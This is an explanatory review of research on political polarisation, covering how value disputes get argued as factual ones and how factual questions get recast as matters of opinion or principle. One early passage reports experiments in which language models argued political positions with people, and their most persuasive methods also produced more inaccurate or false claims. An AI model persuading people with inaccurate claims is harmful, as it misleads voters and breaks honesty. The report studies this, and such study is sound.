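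In experiments in Poland described in *Facts Won't Save Us* (Kossowska and Knorr, 2026), participants read strong arguments against their own views. They revised their opinions less on political subjects, such as abortion and immigration, than on nonpolitical ones, and people at either end of the political spectrum revised theirs less than people in the middle. Kossowska and Knorr attribute this to identity, but high confidence would produce some of the same pattern. By Bayes' rule, evidence that halves the odds of a claim takes someone who is 60 per cent sure down to 43 per cent, but someone who is 98 per cent sure only down to 96.

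The largest experiments on information and political opinion used conversational AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues. The most effective instruction they tried was telling a model to fill its case with facts and evidence, which was about 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had models talk with people about candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, and they shifted preferences more than political advertisements usually do.

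These results differ from those of the 2016 fact-checks, which left feelings about Trump almost unchanged. This may be because a fact-check supplies one fact chosen by a journalist, while a chatbot can supply dozens and fit them to the voter. If a voter says they care about hospitals, it can talk about hospitals and keep adding relevant facts until they outweigh the voter's own reasons.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some of the "facts" were false, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Each model also argued for only one side, so the experiments show that information can move positions, but not that it brings opponents together. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* did measure polarisation, using language models to present counterarguments to about 3,300 people in Britain and the United States.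 Participants were less polarised, in both their policy views and their feelings about the parties, when the counterargument came from a supporter of their own party than when it came from an opponent or someone neutral. The other features of the counterarguments that the researchers varied had no detectable effect on polarisation.

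## Value disputes argued as factual disputes

People whose values differ often argue about facts, although facts rarely change a political position that rests on something else. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many politicians said they were following the science when they closed schools or ordered people to stay at home. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a closure would prevent, but their estimates could not show how much weight to give a year of lost schooling against the lives of people in their nineties. The political theorist Cristóbal Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, notes that governments set such priorities without democratic deliberation. Defending these decisions as scientific is an example of scientisation, which means conducting a political conflict as though scientific evidence could settle it.

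### Why people argue about values in factual terms

Factual claims sound neutral. In 2015 the Republican senator Ted Cruz held a hearing on climate change called "Data or Dogma". According to Dotson, in *Why Science Can't Settle Political Disputes*, Cruz said he wanted policy to follow from "the actual science and the actual data", and accused mainstream climate scientists of stifling criticism for political reasons. His opponents said much the same about people like him. The science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz (2004) gives an earlier example in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*. In July 2003 two conservative think tanks published a book accusing liberals of distorting science, and the next month a Democratic congressman, Henry Waxman, published a report accusing the Bush administration of the same thing. Sarewitz points out that both assumed science could guide policy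 if the other side stopped interfering with it.

Politicians can also use expert authority to avoid defending a choice. A minister who says that the science requires a lockdown leaves critics to argue with the scientists. Some institutions barely recognise any arguments except factual ones. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments may restrict imports of genetically modified (GM) food only on the basis of a scientific risk assessment, so a government whose voters dislike GM food for other reasons has to present their objection as one about safety.

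Liberal political philosophy gives people a more principled reason to present moral objections as factual ones. Many liberals, following John Rawls, hold that a government may coerce people only for reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. The claim that a practice spreads disease meets this standard more easily than the claim that it is sinful, because believers and unbelievers both want to avoid disease. Some of these philosophers apply the restriction only to controversial moral claims. Bellolio cites Harry Brighouse, who argues that controversial factual claims are exempt because people's identities depend less on them. Under that rule, someone whose real objection is moral has a good reason to look for a factual one.

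### How science can make a controversy worse

Scientisation may polarise people in stages. Each side finds evidence that suits it, and both exploit whatever remains uncertain. The factual claims become signs of loyalty, and meanwhile nobody negotiates over the values that started the dispute. Sarewitz's 2004 article explains most of this sequence without assuming that anyone lies or reasons badly. He observed that governments had paid for large bodies of research on climate change, nuclear waste and GM crops to help resolve disputes, but that the disputes had often grown. He argued that good research had itself made them worse.

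Sarewitz begins with the 2000 American presidential election, which depended on who had won Florida, a question that seems ideal for experts. The first full count there showed a difference of about 1,800 votes between George W. Bush and Al Gore out of nearly six million. The certified margin was 537 in Bush's favour, but the count left out more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show either no vote or too many. Sarewitz imagines both parties handing the problem to disinterested experts. Statisticians would have modelled the errors of each type of voting machine, psychologists would have studied confusing ballot designs, and engineers would have investigated why some punches failed to pierce the card. They would still have needed a rule for what counted as a vote, and an unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* found that either man could have won, depending on the rule. A Supreme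 Court ruling ended the dispute after 36 days, and most of the country accepted Bush as president without ever agreeing on the number of votes.

Environmental disputes are complicated, and research on them produces what Sarewitz calls an "excess of objectivity", meaning enough sound facts to support several positions. For example, someone might argue that emissions warm the planet, that warming makes extreme weather worse, and that cutting emissions will therefore reduce storm damage. In 2004 an opponent could answer each step with published research, including studies that attributed rising storm losses mainly to where people build and how much they own. Nobody can consider every fact about a problem like this, so everyone has to select, and their values help determine which facts seem important. Issues in Science and Technology's *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics* describes the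 same pattern in arguments over the yields and profits of GM crops. Supporters cite surveys of farmers, which describe real conditions but often have methodological weaknesses. Opponents cite controlled experiments, which are more rigorous but may not show what an ordinary farmer will experience, so each side has a respectable reason to discount the other's evidence.

Scientists may disagree because of their training. Oceanographers wanted to track global warming by timing sound waves across the ocean, but biologists feared that the noise would harm whales. When a National Research Council study could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out, the oceanographers concluded that they could go ahead, and the biologists concluded that their concern was justified. Scientists split in a similar way in 2001, after Ignacio Chapela and David Quist reported that genes from GM maize had spread into native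 Mexican varieties. Their strongest critics worked on engineering individual plants, while their supporters studied ecosystems. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops, called the paper worthless because of its laboratory methods. The ecologist Allison Snow acknowledged the flaws but thought half of it well supported. Sarewitz concludes that such disagreements would remain even without conflicts of interest, because a scientist's discipline makes some benefits and dangers easier to see than others.

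Sarewitz also argues that political conflict increases scientific uncertainty. From the 1980s, scientists studied how fast water moves through the rock at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the Department of Energy wanted to bury nuclear waste. For over a decade their estimates stayed between 0.1 and 1 millimetre a year, slow enough to meet the safety standards. Under pressure from outside reviewers, the department then dug a tunnel. Samples from it contained isotopes from Cold War weapons tests, which suggested that some water had travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then put the rate between 1 and 30 millimetres a year, though later attempts to reproduce the isotope results were inconsistent. Sarewitz thinks the uncertainty grew because more disciplines and interests became involved. But it may also have grown because the early estimates were wrong and political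 opposition forced someone to check them, in which case the controversy improved the science.

Saying that "the evidence is insufficient" can conceal a judgement about which mistake would be worse. At Love Canal in New York State, where a neighbourhood stood on a toxic-waste dump, state scientists designed their analyses to avoid wrongly calling the area unsafe, while scientists allied with the homeowners designed theirs to avoid wrongly calling it safe. Even if both groups had thought it 30 per cent likely that the waste was making people ill, they could have disagreed about evacuation. If ignoring a real danger is five times as bad as evacuating people needlessly, evacuation is justified when the probability exceeds about 17 per cent, but if the two mistakes are equally bad, it has to exceed 50 per cent. Each group could then sincerely claim to be following the evidence. Dotson argues that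 industry demands for "sound science" exploit such uncertainty, because a company can go on selling a risky product while regulators wait for proof.

When people argue a value dispute as a factual one, the values tend to go undiscussed. Surveys in many European countries found that most people would not buy GM food even if it were safe, environmentally friendly and cheaper than the alternative. They were worried about the motives of multinational companies, the future of European farming and the effects of globalisation. Better safety tests would not address these concerns, but a government that wants to keep GM food out still has to dispute the tests. People who at first disliked only a company's power may come to distrust toxicology as well.

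Sarewitz therefore wants people to argue about values before they commission research. He suggests, half playfully, a "quiet period" when a controversy reaches gridlock, during which anyone who made a scientific claim in public debate would also have to state their relevant values and interests. Politicians who refused to act could no longer say they were waiting for more research. He notes that the United States passed its main environmental laws around 1970, when scientists knew much less about the environment than in 2004.

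### Tornadoes and abortion

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr. used two imagined cases to show when information can settle a dispute. In the first, people in an auditorium learn that a tornado may be heading towards them. They all want to survive, so once they know its path they will agree on whether to go down to the basement. In the second, the same people must decide whether to allow abortion in their community. Scientific information might interest them, but they have no common goal for it to serve, so they will have to bargain or vote. Pielke calls the first situation "tornado politics" and the second "abortion politics". Scientisation occurs when people treat a dispute of the second kind as if information could settle it.

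Real disputes rarely fit either case exactly. Even in the auditorium, a nervous teenager and a parent with a sleeping baby might disagree about how likely a tornado must be before they would move, and people who disagree about abortion also disagree about facts, such as how much distress it causes. Pielke's contrast is most useful as a test of whether opponents would still disagree after accepting the same forecast, as Clara and Dan do about the minimum wage.

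Eva Lövbrand and Gunilla Öberg objected to the idea of separating facts from values again. In *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, Sarewitz and Pielke (2005) accepted that science and politics cannot be cleanly separated. They argued that political action happens when one side gains enough power to impose its view, or when someone finds an option that both sides prefer to continuing the fight, and that neither requires opponents to agree about the nature of knowledge. Imposing a view need not reduce polarisation. Republican control of the government helped the Yucca Mountain project to advance in 2002, and in 2010 the Obama administration moved to abandon it.

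### Kahan's change of view

Before his work on identity-protective cognition, Kahan thought that arguing about facts spared people a worse argument about values. *The Secret Ambition of Deterrence* (1999) considers why people who disagree about the death penalty or gun control talk so much about whether these policies reduce crime. Ellsworth and Ross had already found that beliefs about deterrence mattered little to most people's views on executions. Kahan thought people were moved by the message a law sends about whose morals and way of life deserve respect. An open argument about that tends to become insulting. Deterrence is a duller subject that both sides can discuss in the same terms, since everyone opposes murder, and Kahan valued it for cooling the moral conflict.

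Kahan and Braman (2003), in *More Statistics, Less Persuasion*, measured people's cultural outlooks using the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. People with egalitarian or solidaristic outlooks tended to support gun control, and those with hierarchical or individualist outlooks tended to oppose it. These outlooks predicted opinions on guns better than sex, race, region or political ideology did. If people care mainly about what guns symbolise, such as self-reliance or violence, more studies of guns and crime will persuade few of them. Kahan and Braman urged academics to help citizens debate the cultural issue openly and respectfully instead.

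Several critics replied in the same law review. In *Fact-Free Gun Policy?*, Cook and Ludwig (2003) pointed out that the cultural measures, together with people's social, religious and regional backgrounds, explained only 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes to gun control, and they saw no reason to assume that facts were irrelevant to the other 92 per cent. They also noted that attitudes to smoking and unprotected sex, both culturally sensitive subjects, had changed dramatically after epidemiologists discovered the dangers. Gertrud Fremling and John Lott replied with *The Surprising Finding That "Cultural Worldviews" Don't Explain People's Views on Gun Control*, and David Mustard with *Culture Affects Our Beliefs About Firearms, But Data Are Also Important*. Lott was known for arguing that guns reduce crime, while Cook and Ludwig had written about the costs of gun violence. In *Caught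 in the Crossfire* (2003), Kahan and Braman joked that anyone who despaired of consensus in the gun debate should be heartened to see their critics agree.

Culture is the best single predictor, but all the predictors together explain only 8 per cent of the variation, which weakens the claim that culture is the main explanation. The unexplained 92 per cent is not evidence for the influence of facts, because it also includes careless answers and any values that the survey measured badly or missed.

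Kahan and Braman replied that Cook and Ludwig's own analysis linked cultural outlook to smoking and condom use. They reasoned that everyone had heard the health warnings, so outlook should make no difference if people simply responded to information. This does not follow, since two people could accept the same risk and differ in how much they enjoy smoking. Their evidence from advertising is stronger. Some of the most effective antismoking advertisements gave no health information and showed tobacco executives testifying that cigarettes were not addictive. When the industry persuaded California to replace advertisements attacking tobacco companies with traditional health warnings, the decline in smoking slowed and eventually reversed. Still, the executives' testimony looks shameful only to viewers who already know that cigarettes are addictive. Epidemiology probably helped give smoking its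 bad reputation, which would make Cook and Ludwig partly right.

In "The Cognitively Illiberal State" (2007), Kahan concluded that arguing about policy in factual terms had moved the moral conflict into people's beliefs about facts. As the Cultural Cognition Project summarises his argument, most citizens of liberal societies no longer try to impose their vision of the good life on one another. They agree that laws should secure goods such as health, safety and prosperity, but they divide along cultural lines over which laws will do so. Because these beliefs show what kind of person someone is, people interpret even a purely practical argument for a law as support for one group's way of life. Kahan uses the term "cognitive illiberalism" for the underlying tendency of officials and citizens to unconsciously fit their perceptions of risk to their own idea of a good life while believing that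 they are neutral. He proposed designing policies in which people with opposing outlooks could each see their own values affirmed.

Conversation within groups could strengthen this effect. Kahan and Braman (2006), in *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy*, describe how this may happen when slightly more than half of a group believes a factual claim. Members hear more arguments for the claim than against it. Those who weakly believe it express certainty to gain approval, and those who doubt it keep quiet. The group soon seems unanimous, and another group that started with a slight majority the other way becomes equally sure of the opposite. This would help explain why beliefs about guns and global warming cluster.

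Kahan, Braman and three colleagues tested part of this theory with a film of a political demonstration. American law protects speech more than conduct, so a court may have to decide whether protesters were only trying to persuade people or were intimidating them. Half of the roughly 200 participants believed the film showed a protest against abortion outside a clinic. The others believed it showed a protest outside a military recruitment centre against the ban on openly gay soldiers. Participants with opposing outlooks disagreed about whether the same protesters had obstructed and threatened people, depending on whether they sympathised with the cause. Their opinions of the protest therefore affected how they applied a factual test that is supposed to keep judges' opinions out of rulings. The experiment cannot show whether factual questions divided people more than open moral questions would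 have, because it compared two causes rather than two kinds of question.

### Where the argument is weak

Evidence sometimes helps to end a political dispute. Sarewitz himself names the 1987 treaty to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer as the most obvious example. He attributes its success partly to a favourable diplomatic climate and to DuPont's development of substitutes, but governments would not have known what to phase out if scientists had not identified the chemicals. Researchers who study long-running controversies are also likely to overlook disputes that evidence settled quickly, so their cases cannot show how often science fails to end a dispute.

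Research has since reduced some of the uncertainties in the 2004 article, despite the bitter controversy. Sceptics had cited a discrepancy between temperatures measured at the surface and in the lower atmosphere as evidence against global warming. A US government report in 2006 found that much of the discrepancy came from errors in the satellite and balloon data. For more than two decades, climate scientists had also estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5 degrees of warming. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 degrees. But Sarewitz had predicted that resolving the temperature discrepancy would not settle the political dispute, and Republicans and Democrats are still far apart on climate policy.

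Calling something a value dispute can also excuse people who deny good evidence. Sarewitz acknowledges that some people manipulate facts and that some research is poor, but thinks eliminating both would have little effect on the controversies he describes. That understates the role of manipulation in the case of tobacco. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway documented how cigarette companies deliberately spread doubt about whether smoking was harmful. Whether smoking causes cancer is a factual question, even though how far a government should restrict an adult's freedom to smoke is a question of values. Treating both as matters of outlook would have helped the companies keep the harm in doubt. Kahan and Braman avoid this mistake by saying that policy questions can have true answers and that citizens can come to recognise them.

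It is also unclear whether arguing openly about values would polarise people less. Americans have been divided over abortion, the standard example of an open moral dispute, for half a century. In Barron and colleagues' experiment, people who had first thought about their values disagreed more about the facts. Sarewitz's confidence in political settlement also looks less justified since the 2020 election. Courts rejected dozens of lawsuits by Donald Trump and his allies, yet polls over the following years found that most Republicans did not think Joe Biden had won legitimately. The Supreme Court could end the 2000 election dispute because the losing side accepted its authority, and polarisation can weaken that acceptance.

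A direct test would randomly assign opponents to argue the same value dispute in either factual or moral terms, then measure how far apart they were on facts and policy and how much they disliked each other. Without such a test, support for the full sequence comes mostly from case studies, which show scientisation and conflict growing together but are weaker evidence of which came first. People who already distrust each other may demand scientific proof because they will not accept each other's judgement.

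### Whether citizens owe each other factual justification

Bellolio argues that liberals who think coercive laws need a justification acceptable to all reasonable citizens must also justify the factual claims behind those laws. He calls this the "liberal duty of factual justification". It applies mainly to people who make or defend laws, not to private citizens in everyday arguments.

One reason Bellolio considers for denying the duty is Brighouse's view that factual beliefs matter less to people's identities than moral ones. Bellolio replies that some factual beliefs matter a great deal. Christianity depends on a historical claim about the resurrection, and in the United States opinions on climate change have become a mark of political identity. He adds that exempting factual claims would allow leaders to base policy on any claim they liked. He cites Donald Trump, who has called climate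 change a Chinese hoax, Jair Bolsonaro, who has called it a Marxist conspiracy, and Javier Milei, who has called it a socialist lie.

Bellolio also argues that a law can depend as much on a fact as on a principle. For centuries popes claimed authority over western Europe on the basis of a decree by the emperor Constantine. The claim assumed both that people should respect ancient decrees and that Constantine had issued this one. When scholars showed that the decree was forged, the claim lost its basis, though nobody had refuted the principle. The philosopher Klemens Kappel describes the purest modern case, in which two people disagree about a policy only because they disagree about one fact, as Anna and Ben do.

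The other reason for denying the duty is that experts can settle factual questions. Catriona McKinnon, for example, holds that denying human-caused warming falls outside reasonable disagreement, which would mean that governments owe deniers no justification. Bellolio answers that many people who reject the scientific consensus are sincere and believe that science is on their side. Following the philosopher Neil Levy, he argues that liberals and conservatives both defer to people who seem knowledgeable and share their values, and that on climate change the liberals happened to trust the right people. He therefore calls those who got it wrong epistemically unlucky rather than unreasonable.

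On this view, a government still need not teach creationism or treat vaccines as a cause of autism. It must give people who believe these things a justification, but not a policy that fits their beliefs. Bellolio leaves open what would count as an adequate justification. If a clear public account of the evidence is enough, most governments could meet the duty fairly easily. If the account must also rest on standards that sceptics accept, climate sceptics might be able to block a carbon tax by rejecting the methods of climate science.

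A duty to justify factual claims to those who doubt them would at least remove one incentive for scientisation, because politicians could no longer avoid justifying their position by turning a moral objection into a factual one. But it might also prolong the argument over facts. A health minister who has to justify an estimate of Covid deaths to every sceptic has less time to explain why preventing those deaths should take priority over a year of school.

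## Factual disputes argued as value disputes

People also make the reverse mistake, treating a question that evidence could answer as a matter of opinion or principle. Scientific American's *Why People "Fly from Facts"* gives an example. One person says that a study showed vaccines cause autism. Another replies that the researcher lost his medical licence and that a large body of later work has found no link. The first person then says that parents still have the right to decide for their own children. Whether they should have that right is a legitimate question, but it has no bearing on whether vaccines cause autism.

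People who call a question a matter of opinion usually mean that it has no correct answer or that nobody can know it, so their opponents need not be mistaken. If they call it a matter of principle instead, they usually think it has a right answer that evidence about consequences cannot change.

Either move could make the disagreement between Anna and Ben permanent. Ben opposes the minimum-wage rise only because he expects 20,000 lost jobs, and an estimate of 9,000 would raise his score to +28 and make him a supporter. If he decides during the argument that the state has no business setting wages at all, and counts this as a fixed 150 against any rise, his score at 9,000 lost jobs falls to −122. Even at zero lost jobs it is −50, so no estimate of job losses can change his mind, although the argument began over one.

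### Putting a belief out of reach of evidence

*The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability* (Friesen, Campbell and Kay, 2015) reports four experiments. In one, 174 Americans who supported or opposed same-sex marriage read supposed scientific findings about how children raised by same-sex couples turn out. The findings supported some participants' positions and undermined others'. People on both sides were more likely to call same-sex marriage a question of moral opinion when the findings went against them, and more likely to say that their view rested on facts when the findings suited them.

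Deciding that the findings are beside the point goes further than rejecting a study, because it dismisses all of them at once. A person who disputes a finding has to look for a flaw in it, and may have to do so again when the next study appears.

The researchers chose who read which findings, so the two groups should have started with much the same reasons, and at least one group misreported them. It is less clear which group did. Someone who supports same-sex marriage because they believe in equal treatment never needed evidence about children, and is right to call an unwelcome study irrelevant. If supporters held their view for that reason, the mistaken ones would be those who read a welcome study and decided that their view had always rested on facts. Some participants may therefore have turned a value dispute into a factual one.

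Another experiment tested whether thinking about evidence makes people less extreme. The researchers told about half of 179 Americans that anyone could look up President Obama's record on matters such as job creation. All the participants then rated his performance in five areas. The reminder reduced the gap between his supporters' and opponents' ratings by about 40 per cent. According to Friesen, opponents softened their criticism more than supporters toned down their praise.

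The result is striking because the reminder contained no information about Obama's record. But each combination of group and opinion had about 45 people, so the true effect could be much smaller. The participants may also have exaggerated less because they knew somebody could check, without changing their opinion of Obama.

The other two experiments were about religion. Highly religious people reported stronger beliefs after reading that science would never be able to test God's existence than after reading that it might one day be able to. When religious participants read that the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had removed the need for God, they gave more weight to reasons that no discovery could disprove, such as the claim that a moral life is impossible without God. They gave relatively less weight to archaeological and historical evidence.

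Friesen sees the same pattern in the American argument over the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed under Obama. He draws on the journalist Jonathan Chait, who noticed that critics at first predicted that the law would sign up only people who already had insurance, would not reduce the number of uninsured, and would send premiums soaring. Friesen says the data contradicted all three predictions. Critics then argued that the government should not spend other people's money on health insurance. That may have been a retreat, but many of them probably held this view from the start and had used the predictions because they expected them to persuade more people, in which case the later argument was more candid.

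### Telling statements of fact from statements of opinion

People may also misclassify a question without any evidence having threatened them. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, analysed a survey in which 2,500 Americans sorted 12 claims into statements of fact and statements of opinion. A statement of fact, on their definition, is one that objective evidence can prove or disprove, so it can be false. Half of the claims were statements of fact, and each party's side had three of each kind. These are six of the 12:

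| Claim | Correct answer | Whose side it suits | Answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama was born in the United States | Fact | Democrats | 70 |
| US health care costs per person are the highest in the developed world | Fact | Democrats | 78 |
| The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old | Fact (false) | Republicans | 26 |
| A $15 federal minimum wage is essential for the economy's health | Opinion | Democrats | 69 |
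| Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient | Opinion | Republicans | 61 |
| Diversity helps make America great | Opinion | Democrats | 48 |

On average, people classified 60 per cent of the claims correctly, when guessing would give 50. Nearly 46 per cent of respondents got six or fewer right, which Mettler and Mondak count as no better than chance. If everyone had guessed, about 61 per cent would have scored that low.

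Counting right answers doesn't distinguish guessers from partisans. A Democrat who called every claim that suited Democrats a fact and every other claim an opinion would get exactly six of the twelve right, about what a guesser would get. Mettler and Mondak therefore scored accuracy and partisan bias separately. Someone with nine right answers and three wrong ones scores 50 per cent for accuracy. The average was 27 per cent for accuracy and 29 per cent for partisan bias, with 45 per cent due to other errors. Random guessing would produce about 11 per cent for accuracy and the same for partisan bias.

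Education, cognitive ability and knowledge of politics made people more accurate, but mostly by reducing the other errors, while the partisan error hardly changed. The partisan error rose with affective polarisation, which the survey measured as the difference between people's feelings towards four leading Democrats and four leading Republicans. The more people preferred their own side's politicians, the more they thought their side had the facts and the other side had opinions. The effect was stronger among Republicans. A single survey cannot show whether the polarisation came before the error.

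Some of this partisanship is expressive responding, in which people give the answer that supports their side rather than the one they believe. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair ran experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel, letting some of them say whether they agreed with a claim before they classified it as fact or opinion. They estimate that expressive responding had inflated the partisan gap by 50 to 60 per cent in the United States and about 30 per cent in Israel. Removing it did not make people more accurate, because some of the insincere answers had been right by luck.

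The wording probably misled people too. Only about a quarter recognised the claim about the Earth's age as a statement of fact, and Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of the rest thought something like "they're wrong, but they're entitled to their opinion". But in everyday English a fact is something true, and people could answer only "fact" or "opinion", so some of the answers marked as wrong may only have meant "I don't believe this". The claim about the $15 minimum wage also has a good deal of fact in it, since the rise would affect the economy whether or not anyone calls it healthy.

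Still, the reaction Mettler and Mondak describe would explain why some corrections fail. Suppose someone says that unemployment is 10.5 per cent, and a friend shows them an official figure of 3.7 per cent. The first person might reply that everyone is entitled to their own opinion. They are not disputing the figure or its source, so a better source would make no difference.

### Holding a belief that millions reject

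Most people know that many others disagree with them about abortion, vaccines or taxes, and this rarely troubles them. Oktar and Lombrozo (2025), in *How Beliefs Persist Amid Controversy*, set out four reasons, which they call paths to persistence:

- On the informational path, people think that those who disagree are more ignorant, more biased or less intelligent.
- On the ontological path, they think that the question is subjective or that nobody can know the answer.
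- On the functional path, they expect a change of mind to damage their relationships or their sense of who they are.
- On the computational path, they do not put in the mental effort that revising the belief would take.

On the ontological path, people treat a factual question as a matter of opinion. Bayes' rule shows why this protects a belief so well. Suppose someone gives odds of 3 to 1 that a food additive is harmful, then learns that most people think it safe. If they think this majority view is half as likely to arise when the additive is harmful as when it is safe, their odds fall to 1.5 to 1. If they think nobody can know, they treat the majority view as equally likely either way, and their odds stay at 3 to 1. The informational path protects the belief less well, because discovering that an opponent is well informed gives them a reason to doubt it.

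Oktar and Lombrozo tested the model with 1,250 Americans on 96 issues from science, politics, morality and religion. Participants said what they thought and guessed how many people disagreed with them. They then saw the true figure from an opinion poll, which put them in the minority on almost every issue. They had usually underestimated the disagreement, by an average of about 27 percentage points. For example, the 13 participants who thought the federal minimum wage was about right guessed that 52 per cent of the public disagreed, when 87 per cent did. Yet in around 85 per cent of all responses, participants said the figure did not make them question their view, and in about 70 per cent they reported no change in belief.

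People appealed to subjectivity or unknowability most often on religious questions and least often on scientific ones, where they more often thought their opponents were ill informed. When an earlier group explained themselves in their own words, 29 per cent of those who kept their view mentioned evidence or competence. About 7 per cent said the matter was subjective or unknowable, and another 14 per cent said something like "everyone is entitled to their opinion".

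The model is more useful as a list of reasons than as a tested account of causes. The study of 96 issues measured only three of the four paths, because questions about the computational path did not detect meaningful differences between people. Together, those three paths predicted who would persist, but people may also call a question subjective because they have already decided not to reconsider it. That would fit the same-sex marriage experiment.

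In *Ideological Differences in Paths to Persistence*, Oktar and Lombrozo (2023) surveyed 2,000 Americans about 12 controversies. Liberals and conservatives persisted in their views at similar rates, but conservatives more often justified keeping controversial views on science by calling the question subjective or unknowable, while liberals tended to reserve such reasons for religion and morality. If people call a question unknowable when the evidence is unwelcome, this difference may have more to do with which scientific findings are in dispute than with how conservatives think.

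Knowing about disagreement doesn't seem to change most people's opinions. In a related study with 813 people, 74 per cent said that learning the figure had not changed their opinion, 13 per cent became neutral, 7 per cent moved towards the other side and 5 per cent moved further from it.

### How an issue becomes a moral one

People who treat a question as one of principle often hold what psychologists call a moral conviction, an attitude they experience as a matter of right and wrong rather than preference or practicality. Linda Skitka measures it by asking people how much their position reflects their core moral beliefs and how much it is connected to their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. Luttrell and Togans (2021) point out that people differ in how much they see their attitude to any given issue as moral.

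People tend to regard their moral convictions as objective truths rather than opinions. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) compares asking people to compromise on these convictions to asking them to compromise on the answer to 2 + 2.

The political scientist Timothy Ryan found the same unwillingness over Social Security funding, which sounds like a question of accounting. He told people that the programme would run out of funds in 2033 and asked whether they would rather raise taxes or cut future benefits. Those who saw the choice in more moral terms were more resistant to compromise and wanted to punish politicians who compromised. Ryan also offered participants extra money if they let the researchers donate to a lobby group on the opposing side, and relatively few people with strong moral convictions accepted.

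Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested whether moral arguments create such convictions. Their three experiments, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 Americans, concerned technologies about which few people have settled views. The first was about systems that help the police watch for crime, and the other two were about algorithms that help companies choose whom to hire. Some participants read a moral argument against the technology, for example that it could do harm, intrude on people's freedom or discriminate. Others read a practical argument that it was expensive and inefficient, and a control group read only a neutral description.

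Both moral and practical arguments turned people against the technology. The moral arguments also made people see the issue in more moral terms, while the practical arguments had the opposite effect, though only marginally in the first experiment. In the third experiment, people who had read the moral argument were less willing to compromise, as measured by support for a political candidate, readiness to work with a manager and a game played for real money. Kodapanakkal and colleagues had also expected practical arguments to make people more willing to compromise, but their summary of the results reports no such effect.

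These effects were modest, and the ones the researchers planned the third experiment around were about a fifth of a standard deviation. The two messages also differed in content as well as tone. Whether a hiring algorithm discriminates is a factual question, just as its cost is, and someone who has just learned that it might discriminate has a good reason to see the matter as a moral one. The experiments show that the choice of argument can lead people to see an issue in more moral terms, but not that those people were confused.

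Campaigners may find it hard to avoid moral arguments. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* reports that moral appeals are more persuasive than practical ones to people who already see the issue in moral terms, and less persuasive to people who do not. Moral language therefore works best on the people campaigners most need to calm, but it may also make those it persuades less willing to compromise.

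### Sacred values and consequences

The psychologist Steven Sloman, who with Cristina Ballarini repeated Kahan's experiment on numeracy and gun control, argues in his book *The Cost of Conviction* (2025) that people too often rely on principle when they should be comparing results. He uses "sacred value" to mean an absolute rule about which actions are permissible. In *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, an article adapted from the book, he says that such rules attract people because they remove the need for trade-offs. Someone buying a house has to decide how much extra commuting a larger kitchen is worth, but a vegetarian never has to weigh the price of a steak against its taste.

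Holding a value sacred is different from giving it a very large weight. Julia, who thinks that one lost job outweighs 25 pay rises, would still support the minimum-wage rise if it destroyed fewer than 4,000 jobs. A person who holds that no government may ever destroy a job would oppose it even if it destroyed only one.

Sloman's main experimental evidence about political language comes from Morgan Marietta, who gave undergraduates arguments about gay marriage, the death penalty, the environment and guns. Some arguments were absolute and did not mention consequences, while others were only about consequences. Students who read the absolute arguments were no more likely to change their opinion, but they were more likely to say that the issue was too important for ordinary democratic discussion and negotiation. Kodapanakkal and colleagues criticise a 2008 study by Marietta, apparently this one,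 for having too few participants and no control group. Without one, the difference could have arisen because arguments about consequences made students more open to negotiation.

The anthropologist Scott Atran found something similar in violent conflicts. Offering Palestinians and Jews money to cooperate with the other side made them angrier and more willing to use violence. A symbolic concession that recognised their sacred values, such as an apology, made them more willing to consider the other side's demands. In his own studies, summarised in an abstract also called *The Cost of Conviction*, Sloman found that presenting an issue in terms of sacred values made people less willing to compromise, more prone to outrage and more ready to act.

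Sloman includes himself in the criticism. He believes that manufacturers should soon produce only electric cars, supports government mandates requiring this, and does not want the public to interfere. He admits that he no longer considers the other material consequences. By following this rule, he can skip the factual questions of how much a mandate would cut emissions and what it would cost drivers.

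He therefore recommends discussing most issues in terms of consequences. People can ask what happens to murders, suicides and mass shootings when a state lets its residents carry concealed weapons, and both sides want fewer of all three. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, found that people's moral judgements changed with whether a dilemma drew attention to rules or to consequences, which gives some reason to think people can make this shift.

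However, this view resembles Friedman's account of economic disputes and has the same weakness, because people who share a goal may still disagree about what to give up for it. Kahan also once hoped that discussing consequences would make the argument about guns less heated, but he later changed his mind.

### Matters of principle

Sometimes people are right to set the evidence aside, as when they condemn a massacre without first studying its economic effects. Friesen, Campbell and Kay accept that there is value in beliefs that no finding can overturn, and Fradera (2015), in *When our beliefs are threatened by facts, we turn to unfalsifiable justifications*, gives their example of the belief that genocide is wrong. Sloman says that a good citizen must hold some values sacred.

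Comparing consequences is not neutral either. Someone who opposes torturing suspects even when it would produce useful information has already answered the value question. Asking them to debate how often torture works assumes that the answer could justify torture, which they deny. Moral conviction also has practical benefits, since people with moral convictions take more part in politics and collective action. The Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?* notes that a group campaigning on moral grounds may want its supporters to be uncompromising, even if legislators then get nothing done.

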